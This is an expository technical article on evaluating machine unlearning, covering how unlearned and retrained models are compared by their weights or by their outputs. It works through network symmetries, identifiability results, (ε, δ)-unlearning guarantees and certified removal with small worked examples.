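# Comparing unlearned models by their weights or by their outputs

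## What unlearning is measured against

Machine unlearning is the removal of some training data's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The field began in response to privacy laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and comparable statutes in California and elsewhere, that let people demand that a company erase their personal data. Erasing the files is not enough if the company has already trained a model on them. In *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that the model still holds patterns that often contain sensitive details of the deleted records. To test an unlearning method, researchers compare its result with a model that never used the data. They can compare the two models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or their predictions.

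### The models in one deletion request

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that sorts photographs of faces into ten age groups, and imagines that some of the people photographed later ask for deletion. The same task was used in a 2023 public competition, the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, named after a machine-learning conference. The photographs of the people who ask for deletion form the *forget set*, about 2% of the training data, and the rest form the *retain set*. The organisers never divided one person's photographs between the two sets (*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition*, 2023), because a network trained on the retain set could then still have learned from the face of someone who had asked for deletion.

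The *original model* is the network trained on all the data, before the requests. It identified the right age group for 98.98% of its training photographs and 96.43% of the test photographs. An unlearning method alters the original model's weights to produce the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is a network trained from scratch in the same way, but only on the retain set. Some papers call it the oracle.

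Retraining is the usual standard of success because a network whose training never touched the forget set can hold nothing specific to it. In the age-classification experiments of Triantafillou and colleagues, the retrained models still classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly, since a network can judge a stranger's age from what it learned about other people. An unlearned model that failed on all of those faces would be a poor copy of the retrained model. Its failures could also help an attacker with membership inference, which means guessing from a model whether a given example was in its training data. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, warn that noticeably poor performance on an example can reveal that somebody deleted it.

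Retraining is too expensive to be a practical unlearning method for large models. A company that received one request a year about a small face classifier could retrain it each time, but large models are far more expensive to train, and requests keep arriving. Kurmanji and colleagues judge that retraining for each new request is not viable in practice. One way to reduce the expense is to divide the training data among several smaller models and retrain only those that used the deleted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this saves nothing when every smaller model used part of the forget set. The competition's organizers rejected any method that took longer than about a fifth of the retraining time, reasoning that nobody would accept imperfect unlearning unless it was much faster than retraining. Researchers still retrain on problems small enough to allow it, to check how far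 they can trust faster methods where retraining is impractical.

The approximate methods, which need less computation, adjust the original model's weights. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to increase the error on the forget set. *Fine-tuning on the retain set* continues training without the forget set and relies on the tendency of networks to lose what they are no longer trained on. *Random relabelling* gives each photograph in the forget set an arbitrary age group and trains on the false labels, often with some training on the retain set afterwards to restore accuracy. *SCRUB*, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's predicted probabilities on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.

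None of these methods can use the retrained model's predictions as a target. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Attribute-to-Delete* how this makes methods that use gradient ascent overshoot on some examples and undershoot on others. The error on a forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but that level is unknown, and different examples reach it at different times.

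Some researchers dispute the standard itself. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the purpose. Someone who deletes photographs because their labels are biased, for example, may want the highest possible error on them, regardless of how a retrained model would perform. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, object that the comparison can fail models that contain nothing of the forget set. A network with random weights is one such model, yet its weights and predictions are both far from the retrained model's. That network is useless, but the same problem arises with one retrained with different settings. Failure to match a particular retrained model therefore doesn't prove that the data's influence remains. Georgiev and colleagues accept this and allow any useful reference models that do not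 depend on the forget set, though they still use ordinary retraining as the default.

### A distribution of models, and two definitions of success

It is slightly misleading to speak of "the" retrained model, because training is random. The network begins from random weights, and the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, feeds it the photographs in small batches in random order. Two runs on the same retain set give two networks with different weights and slightly different predictions, and neither has a better claim to be the right answer. The target is therefore a distribution: the whole range of models that retraining could return, each with its probability. An unlearning method produces a distribution too, since it starts from an original model that came out of random training. Exact unlearning means that the two distributions are the same. (A relaxed version, (ε, δ)-unlearning,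 requires only that they be nearly indistinguishable.)

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, noticed that this leaves something open. A model can be a list of weights, or it can be a rule that turns photographs into predictions, and the distributions might agree under one description and differ under the other. Write H(R) for the distribution of models that training on the retain set R can return, and S for the distribution that results from applying the unlearning method to original models. There are then two notions of exact unlearning:

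- *Over weights:* d_w(S, H(R)) = 0, where d_w measures the difference between two distributions over weight space, the space in which each point is one full setting of the network's parameters.
- *Over input-output maps:* d_out(S, H(R)) = 0, where d_out measures the difference between two distributions over the functions that the networks compute, or more simply over their outputs.

Retraining satisfies both definitions by construction. Any method that satisfies the definition over weights also satisfies the one over outputs, because the weights determine the outputs, but the reverse does not hold. For example, one method from Georgiev and colleagues leaves the original model's weights unchanged and subtracts from each prediction an estimate of the forget set's contribution. If the estimates were perfect, users would receive the age guesses of a retrained model, but the weights on the company's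 disk would still be the ones trained on the deleted photographs. Georgiev and colleagues see reasons to change the weights too, because privacy may require the company to delete the original model, and the company may want to give the model itself to others.

Researchers have never settled on one definition of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues report that Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 and defined success by outputs. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) also uses outputs, defining an exact method as one whose outputs exactly match those of a model trained without the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning over the model's parameters but measure outputs, as do Georgiev and colleagues.

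Comparing whole distributions takes many training runs, so many papers compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. The standard measure for weights is the Euclidean, or L2, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two models' weights. Thudi and colleagues call this distance between the unlearned and the retrained model the *verification error*.

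### Why weights are hard to compare

Papers often explain only briefly why they avoid comparing weights. A blog post on *Attribute-to-Delete* by Georgiev, Park and colleagues says only that comparing overparameterised models (those with more weights than they need to fit their data) is extremely difficult. Such remarks cover at least three separate difficulties, and solving one does not solve the others.

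Thudi and colleagues illustrate the symmetry objection with a counterexample. Reordering the hidden units in a layer of the face classifier, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. But the weights are now in different places in the list, so the verification error is no longer zero. Thudi and colleagues still recommend this measure, partly because identical weights guarantee identical outputs. Symmetry is mainly a problem for comparisons between single models. Standard random initialisation treats the units of a layer alike, so retraining is exactly as likely to produce a reordered copy of a model as the model itself, and the distribution H(R) already contains both.

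Good performance does little to determine a network's weights. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows this with fifty networks trained on a problem in number theory, each about 99% accurate. It blends the weights of every pair in varying proportions. None of the 1,225 pairs stayed accurate at every blend, and accuracy at the worst blend was about 44% on average. The study did not align the networks' units before blending, and it treats such drops in accuracy, or barriers, as expected from symmetry. The barriers alone cannot show how much of the drop comes from the units being in a different order and how much from real differences between the networks.

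Distances between weights are also sensitive to small changes in training, even when no units are reordered. Thudi and colleagues point out that training on the same data in the same order, from the same initial weights, can still end at different final weights because of numerical instabilities in floating-point arithmetic. Verification error is therefore noisy, since it depends on which retrained model is used for the comparison. Changes to the training recipe are a more serious problem. Goel and colleagues note that L2 distances are not comparable across architectures, or across settings such as the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The obvious remedy for noise is to train several retrained models and measure the distances between them, which shows how far apart two correct models can be expected to lie, but this multiplies the compute needed. Thudi and colleagues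 also object that anyone who has the retrained model could simply use it, though this objection applies equally to comparing predictions with it.

Triantafillou et al. and Georgiev et al. compare outputs because distributions of models are hard to compare directly when each model has so many weights. The L2 distance between two models is easy to compute at any size, but two distributions are harder to tell apart in a space with "millions or billions of dimensions", as Georgiev et al. describe it. Triantafillou et al. say that statistical tests are computationally hard to run directly on so many parameters. Sample size is also a problem. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition used 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models for its face classifier, a network with roughly eleven million weights. With so many more dimensions than models, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly,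 even if both came from the same distribution, so perfect separation on those samples isn't evidence that the distributions differ. Both teams instead reduce each model to one number per example, such as a rescaled version of its confidence in the correct age group, and compare the distributions of those numbers. This makes the problem tractable but leaves open what the weights might still contain.

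### Two weight distances with opposite readings

Some papers treat a small weight distance as a good sign and others a large one, because they measure the unlearned model against different models. Verification error is the weight distance between the unlearned model and the retrained model, and Goel and colleagues report that earlier work counts a small value as success. The *distance from the original* is the weight distance between the unlearned model and the original model, and *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) treats a large value as a good sign.

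Siddiqui and colleagues study relearning, the return of forgotten material under further training. In image classifiers that had unlearned a set of atypical pictures, accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, close to a retrained model's. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy rose back to nearly 100% for several methods, while the retrained model's stayed the same. Methods that had moved the weights further from the original model's generally resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that a model whose weights have barely changed may still hold the forgotten material in dormant form.

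The two readings are partly compatible. Let D be the distance between the original and the retrained model, and let v be the verification error. By the triangle inequality, the unlearned model is between D − v and D + v from the original. A method with a small verification error must therefore move the model about as far from the original as retraining does. That distance may well be large, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply on the straight line between the original and the retrained model, even when both began from the same initial weights. But almost none of the sphere of radius D around the original is near the retrained model, so a model can be at the right distance from the original and still be far from the retrained one. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that a random or destructive update can move a model far from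 the original while ruining it. For example, adding enough noise to the face classifier's weights would move it far from the original but leave it unable to predict anyone's age.

A short distance between weights can also mislead. Georgiev and colleagues conclude from their experiments that there is a model close to the original in weight space whose predictions resemble those of a retrained model. Judged by its outputs, that model has nearly succeeded at unlearning, although its weights barely differ from those learned on the full data.

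## How different weights can compute the same function

The reordering of hidden units that Thudi and colleagues use as a counterexample is a *symmetry*, a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every input. A network's symmetries depend on its architecture, and most networks have several kinds.

### Reordering units

Take a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of incoming weights W₁, adds a vector of biases b₁, applies an activation function σ to each hidden unit separately, and multiplies the result by the outgoing weights W₂:

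f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each hidden unit has one row of W₁, one entry of b₁ and one column of W₂. To reorder the units, use a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The reordering turns W₁ into PW₁, b₁ into Pb₁ and W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on every unit in the same way, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The transpose Pᵀ undoes P, so

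W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁)

and the output is unchanged. In a deeper network every hidden layer l can have its own permutation Pₗ. The weights between layers l − 1 and l then become PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ, with the inputs and the final outputs left in their places.

A layer of n units has n! orderings. If no two units in a layer have identical weights, the number of reordered copies of a network is the product of the factorials of its layer widths. One layer of 512 units gives 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, copies, and two such layers give about 10²³³³.

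The copies are not close together. Reordering the weights doesn't change their values, so all copies have the same length, meaning their L2 distance from zero. But if a wide layer's weights average out to roughly zero, a random reordering typically moves its weight vector by about √2 times its length, which is also the typical distance between two unrelated weight vectors of that length. Judged by L2 distance alone, a model and its reordered copy therefore look unrelated. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), reports that Hecht-Nielsen looked for a way around this redundancy in 1990 and constructed a cone-shaped region of weight space that contains a reordered copy of every network.

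### Rescaling units

Permuting the hidden units before the activation function σ has the same effect as permuting them after it, so the outgoing weights can undo the permutation and leave the network's function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues state the general rule that if transforming the hidden units before σ is equivalent to applying some transformation, possibly a different one, after σ, the outgoing weights can undo it.

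The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any c > 0. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can have a different c, and c can be any positive number, so these symmetries are continuous and can move the weights arbitrarily far. A negative c does not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. With tanh, an older activation function, the only such change is to flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, which works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A layer of n tanh units therefore has 2ⁿ choices of sign for each of its n! orderings.

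Other common components add their own symmetries. Batch normalisation standardises a unit's input across a batch of examples, so multiplying the weights that feed the unit by a positive constant doesn't change its output, even if no other weights are adjusted. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the final weights of every class doesn't change the probabilities.

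### An example with four weights

A network small enough to work by hand shows how little L2 distance can reveal about outputs. It has one input, two ReLU units, no biases, incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 1):

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + 1 ReLU(−x)

At x = 1, only the unit with incoming weight 2 is active, so f(1) = 3 × 2 = 6. At x = −1, only the other unit is active, so f(−1) = 1. The table shows the effect of four changes to the weights.

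| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Distance moved | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Swap the two units | (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | 5.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Rescale the first unit by 10 | (20, −1) | (0.3, 1) | 18.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Flip the sign of the last weight | (2, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Average the original and swapped weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

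Swapping the units changes the incoming weights by 3 each and the outgoing weights by 2 each, a distance of √(9 + 9 + 4 + 4) = √26, or about 5.1. Rescaling moves the weights more than three times as far. Neither changes the output for any x. Flipping the sign of one outgoing weight moves the network by only 2, but changes f(−1) from 1 to −1. If the original network were the retrained model, the sign-flipped network would have the lowest verification error of the three and the rescaled one the highest, even though the rescaled network's outputs match the original's exactly.

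The last row shows that the order of the units alone can produce a barrier like those between the fifty number-theory networks. The original and its swapped copy compute the same function, but halfway along the straight line between their weights, f(1) is 2 instead of 6. Researchers therefore often match up the units of two networks before comparing their weights.

### Attention layers

Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers that pass information between tokens (words or parts of words). An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, set how strongly one token attends to another, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, set what information passes between them. The layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so a layer with h heads can have them in any of h! orders without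 changing its output.

Each head also has far more internal freedom than a ReLU unit. The attention score between two tokens, represented by the row vectors x_m and x_n, depends on

x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

No activation function stands between W_Q and W_K, so only their product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ gives the product W_Q Uᵀ (U⁻¹)ᵀ W_Kᵀ, which equals the old one. This change of basis moves queries and keys to new coordinates but keeps their dot products the same. A second invertible matrix can do the same for W_V and W_O. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* and other work on merging transformers use this. In a head of width 64, each of the two invertible matrices has 64² = 4,096 entries, which can vary freely as long as the matrix stays invertible.

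The way a transformer represents word order can remove some of this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods. The original transformer used sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to each token before attention begins and leaves all the symmetries in place. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation between the query and the key, with an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. The matrix U then cancels only if it commutes with these rotations. Matrices that commute with them divide the coordinates into pairs, then rotate and scale each pair separately. At width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding does not reduce the freedom between the value and output matrices.

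Tran and colleagues also describe a symmetry of the entire transformer, found by Theus and others in 2025. The layers pass information to one another in a shared vector space, and rotating that space leaves the output unchanged if every layer is adjusted to match. The symmetry is exact only in networks that use RMSNorm, a form of normalisation.

### Changes that show only on other inputs

Some changes to the weights preserve the output on a dataset but not on every possible input. Suppose that every photograph in the age-classification data had a black border, with pixel values of zero. The weights from the border pixels would always be multiplied by zero, so they could take any values without affecting predictions on those photographs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which one can add to the first layer's weights anything that lies in a direction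 the input data never take.

Two such networks would give the same outputs on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, but could give different outputs for a photograph with a bright border. Comparing outputs on a finite set of inputs can therefore miss a real difference between two functions. The same idea works in later layers, using the inputs that those layers receive. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses it to change an unlearned model's weights while nearly preserving its predictions on the retain set.

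### Training a reordered copy

Networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Relearning tests depend on that response, so it matters which symmetries preserve it. Permutations preserve it under fairly mild conditions.

Write θ for the full list of weights, Π for the matrix that rearranges this list when the units change places, and L(θ) for the loss on a batch of training data. Reordering leaves the outputs alone, so L(Πθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives Πᵀ∇L(Πθ) = ∇L(θ). Because Πᵀ is the inverse of Π, it follows that ∇L(Πθ) = Π∇L(θ): the gradient for the reordered network is the original gradient, reordered. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

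Πθ − η∇L(Πθ) = Π(θ − η∇L(θ))

The left side is the result of reordering the network and then training it for one step, and the right side is the result of doing these in the opposite order. The two networks are still reordered copies of each other after this step, so the same argument applies to every later step. The reordered copy therefore follows a permuted version of the original network's path through weight space and has exactly the same loss at every step. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this by induction for stochastic gradient descent.

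The two networks must receive the same data in the same order. If training also involves randomly switching off units, or other randomness at the level of units, the same random choices must apply to the corresponding units in both networks. The training rule must treat all units in a layer alike, which rules out, for instance, a higher learning rate for the first ten. Momentum and the optimiser Adam qualify, provided that their running averages start at zero or are reordered to match the units. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves the result for Adam in a network trained on modular addition, and its argument allows for weight decay. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, treat the property as the defining feature of a class of learning rules. Optimisers that are themselves produced by machine learning may be an exception, since the Bayesian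 study predicts that the property will fail for them. The result also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, so on real hardware the two training paths may diverge through the floating-point instabilities that Thudi and colleagues describe.

By this result, training preserves the symmetry of the random initial weights, so retraining is as likely to produce Πθ as θ. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and random relabelling also commute with permutation, because they are gradient training on particular data. Using them to unlearn a reordered model therefore gives a reordered version of the unlearned model.

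Training does not commute with rescaling. Let S be the diagonal matrix that multiplies a unit's incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. Again L(Sθ) = L(θ), and differentiating gives ∇L(Sθ) = S⁻¹∇L(θ). For training to commute with rescaling, the right side would have to be S∇L(θ). Instead, each weight's gradient is divided by the same factor that multiplied the weight.

In the four-weight network the difference is large. Train it on the single example x = 1 with a target of 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.001. All three versions start with f(1) = 6:

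- In the original network, the active unit has gradients of 3 for its incoming weight and 2 for its outgoing weight. One step takes the weights to 1.997 and 2.998, and f(1) falls to 5.987.
- In the swapped copy the same numbers appear in the other positions, and f(1) again falls to 5.987.
- In the copy rescaled by 10, the gradients are 0.3 and 20. The weights become 19.9997 and 0.28, and f(1) falls to 5.600.

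The rescaled copy moves about thirty times as far as the original in one step, although their outputs were identical before the step. At a learning rate of 0.1, the original goes to 4.76, close to the target, while the rescaled copy goes to about −34. How fast a model learns or relearns therefore depends on more than its input-output function.

Permutation, unlike rescaling, preserves lengths and angles in weight space, and the derivation above works for any linear symmetry that preserves them. For example, rotating the query and key coordinates of an attention head commutes with plain gradient descent, but generally not with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

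The difference also affects the two definitions of exact unlearning. In the limit of very small steps and without weight decay, gradient descent keeps the square of a ReLU unit's incoming weight minus the square of its outgoing weight constant. (If there are several incoming or outgoing weights, their squares are summed.) That quantity is 4 − 9 = −5 for the active unit in the original network and 400 − 0.09 = 399.91 for the rescaled one, so small-step training cannot turn one network into the other. Ordinary initialisation rarely gives a unit such unequal weights. An unlearning method that rescaled units by large factors would therefore fail the definition over weights, because retraining would almost never produce such models, but it could still satisfy the definition over outputs. Reordering the units at random would not violate either definition.

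### Whether there are other symmetries

The four-weight network's function has a slope of 6 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. Two ReLU units without biases can produce this only if one has a positive incoming weight and the other a negative one, and if the products of their incoming and outgoing weights are 6 and −1 respectively. Swapping and rescaling can turn the original weights into any setting that meets these conditions, so they account for every setting that computes this function. Mathematicians call a network *identifiable* when its function determines its weights up to the standard symmetries. Any further redundancy is a *hidden symmetry*. Hidden symmetries matter for comparing weights because some networks that compute the same function would still have different weights after every permutation and rescaling had been undone.

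Zhao and colleagues credit Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman and Markel (1993) with proving that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, up to permutations and sign changes.

ReLU networks with one hidden layer are nearly as well behaved. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that arbitrarily close to any weight setting there is one with only the standard symmetries. Apart from obvious redundancies, such as units that contribute nothing or units that one could merge, the exceptions all come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan's example is a pair of networks with two inputs and three units:

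f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Every unit of g is a unit of f with the signs of its incoming weights and bias reversed. No permutation or positive rescaling can do this, yet f and g are the same function. By the identity, each reversal leaves a linear term. Here x₁ + x₂, −x₁ and −x₂ add up to zero, so only a constant remains, which the final bias absorbs. After almost any small change to the weights, these terms would no longer cancel.

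In deeper ReLU networks, reversals depend less on coincidences among the weights. The inputs to a second hidden layer come from ReLU units and are never negative, so a unit there with positive weights and a positive bias is always active and acts as a linear function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show that changes to such linear units can compensate for reversing the others. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking layer by layer can miss a redundancy.

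Several theorems show that identifiable deep networks nevertheless exist. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that when no layer is wider than the one before it, there is a region of weight space in which the function determines the weights, apart from certain exceptional settings. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with no hidden layer narrower than the input, but their proof relies on a lemma that Ramakrishnan's pair of networks contradicts. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since proved a stronger theorem that also covers those architectures. It requires only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, and it holds without exceptional settings. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that one can often recover the weights from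 the function alone, up to permutation and scaling.

None of these theorems implies that a typical deep network is identifiable. They guarantee that the networks in some region of positive volume are identifiable, but that region may be small, and other regions of positive volume contain networks with hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues describe several causes of these symmetries. A unit in a later layer may never receive an input that activates it, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Two units in adjacent layers may never be active together, so the weight between them is irrelevant. A later layer may also map a whole range of its inputs to zero, erasing distinctions that earlier layers made.

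To estimate how common such cases are, Grigsby and colleagues measured *functional dimension*, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, which removes one dimension, so the maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The four-weight network has two units and a functional dimension of two, one for each slope. A value below the maximum means the network has a hidden symmetry. They drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several small architectures in which the input and all hidden layers had the same width. With four layers, the share of networks at the maximum was 25% at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, it was 1%, 3% and 5%. Hidden symmetries became more common with depth and less common with width. The percentages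 are a poor guide to how many hidden symmetries a face classifier has, because these networks were untrained and much shallower and narrower.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) describes all the redundancy at once by translating each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. It proves that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. The result covers networks of different shapes, such as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one. These two networks are equal for every x.

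The symmetries of transformers have been fully classified only for parts of the network. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved that, for all but exceptional weights, head permutations and changes of basis are the only symmetries of an attention layer without rotary encoding. Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding result for layers with rotary encoding, which allows a smaller set of basis changes. Both theorems concern a single attention layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete classification across the layers of a deep model. They add that even a full list of symmetries would not settle every comparison, because there is generally no way to certify that an alignment of two networks is the best one. So two large language models whose weights remain far apart after the best available alignment may still compute the same function.

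## What closeness in one space guarantees in the other

Two models can have weights that are far apart and still compute the same function, so a large weight distance is weak evidence that an unlearned model behaves differently from a retrained one. A small distance is better evidence that the two behave alike, because a network's outputs change continuously with its weights.

### From close weights to close outputs

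Thudi and colleagues argue that, for a fixed input x, the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models converge as the verification error v shrinks to zero. They also argue that, near any given setting of the weights, the two outputs differ by at most K × v, where K is the local Lipschitz constant. K depends on x, but for a finite set of inputs, such as the forget set, using the largest K gives a bound that holds for every input in the set.

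The size of K strongly affects how much the outputs can change. In the four-weight network, f(1) is the product of the active unit's two weights, 2 and 3. A small move of length v changes that product by at most about √(2² + 3²) × v, or 3.6v. In the copy rescaled by 10, the weights are 20 and 0.3, and the bound is about 20v. A verification error of 0.01 therefore allows f(1) to change by about 0.036 in the first network and 0.2 in the second, although both compute the same function. At x = 100, both bounds are a hundred times larger. Because the bound grows with x, no single constant covers every input, so the argument requires a finite set of inputs.

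Two networks' outputs will match if their weights are close enough. For large networks, though, the constants that bound the difference in outputs are usually unknown and may be huge, so we usually can't say how close the weights must be. Matching outputs don't guarantee close weights, because reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights a lot without changing its outputs.

### Guarantees for whole distributions

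Formal guarantees concern the distributions of models that retraining and unlearning can return. Write w_u for the weights of an unlearned model and w_r for those of a retrained model, both of them random. A method satisfies *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set E of weight settings,

Pr[w_u ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[w_r ∈ E] + δ

Pr[w_r ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[w_u ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of weight settings can be more than about 1.105 times as likely under one distribution as under the other. A positive δ lets rare outcomes exceed that limit. The inequalities take their form from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. Georgiev and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every possible forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues use a weaker version for one fixed dataset and forget set.

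A guarantee of this kind over weights carries over to outputs with no loss. Let g be anything that one can compute from the weights, such as the age groups that a model predicts for the forget set. Take any set G of possible results, and let E contain every weight setting w for which g(w) is in G. Then "g(w_u) is in G" and "w_u is in E" are the same event, so

Pr[g(w_u) ∈ G] = Pr[w_u ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[w_r ∈ E] + δ = e^ε Pr[g(w_r) ∈ G] + δ

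and the same holds with the two models exchanged. This is the *post-processing* property. It allows g to be random, provided that its randomness is independent of the model, so g could also mean "fine-tune the model for a hundred steps and record its accuracy on the forget set". A guarantee over weights therefore covers relearning tests. A guarantee over outputs alone doesn't, because networks with identical outputs can learn at very different speeds.

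The definition also limits anyone who receives a model and has to say whether it is unlearned or retrained. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that this person takes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models taken for unlearned ones. Triantafillou and colleagues adapt a theorem from differential privacy to show that

FPR + e^ε FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε FPR ≥ 1 − δ

however much computing power the test uses. If the two kinds of model are equally common, adding the inequalities gives a maximum accuracy of (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 0 that is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. A successful test on outputs therefore puts a floor under ε, which is how researchers estimate ε from predictions. A failed one leaves open whether a test on the weights would have succeeded.

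Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, chose to work with weights for this reason. It was unclear to them how much an attacker could recover from inputs and outputs, so they assumed an attacker who holds the weights as well. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), which is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P and equals zero only when the distributions are the same. For any readout function f, they show that

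KL(f(w_u) ‖ f(w_r)) ≤ KL(w_u ‖ w_r)

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of the weights equals the divergence of the readouts plus the average divergence that remains between the weights of models with the same readout. The second term is never negative, which proves the inequality. If f returns the outputs on a test set, no test on those outputs can detect that term, however large it is.

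### Certified removal

Some methods are proven to satisfy a definition over weights. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues introduced *certified removal*, a guarantee that nobody can distinguish a model after removal from one that never saw the data. They built a mechanism for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Sekhari and others extended the approach in 2021. The usual method now moves the weights to within a provable distance of the retrained model's, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference.

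The first step often uses Newton's method. Take the simplest possible age model, a single number w that serves as the guess for everyone, trained to minimise half the squared error on people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Training gives w = 40, the average. Now the 60-year-old asks for deletion. In the form that Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write out in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, the update is

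new w = w + (1/(n − m)) H⁻¹ × (sum of the gradients on the forget set)

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number to forget, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the retain set. Here the gradient on the forgotten example is 40 − 60 = −20, H is 1 and n − m is 4, so the new w is 40 − 20/4 = 35. That is exactly the average of the four remaining ages. The step is exact because this loss is quadratic. For other losses an error remains, and the proof has to supply an upper bound Δ on its length.

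The noise turns a distance into a statistical guarantee. If two clouds of weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are v apart, the KL divergence between them is v²/(2σ²). Golatkar and colleagues prove a version of this for real training runs. They pair each unlearned model with a retrained model that used the same random seed and add noise to both. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is then at most the average of v²/(2σ²) over the seeds. Verification error therefore has a definite meaning relative to the noise, which it lacks on its own. However, enough noise to make any two models indistinguishable also makes them useless, as Golatkar and colleagues point out.

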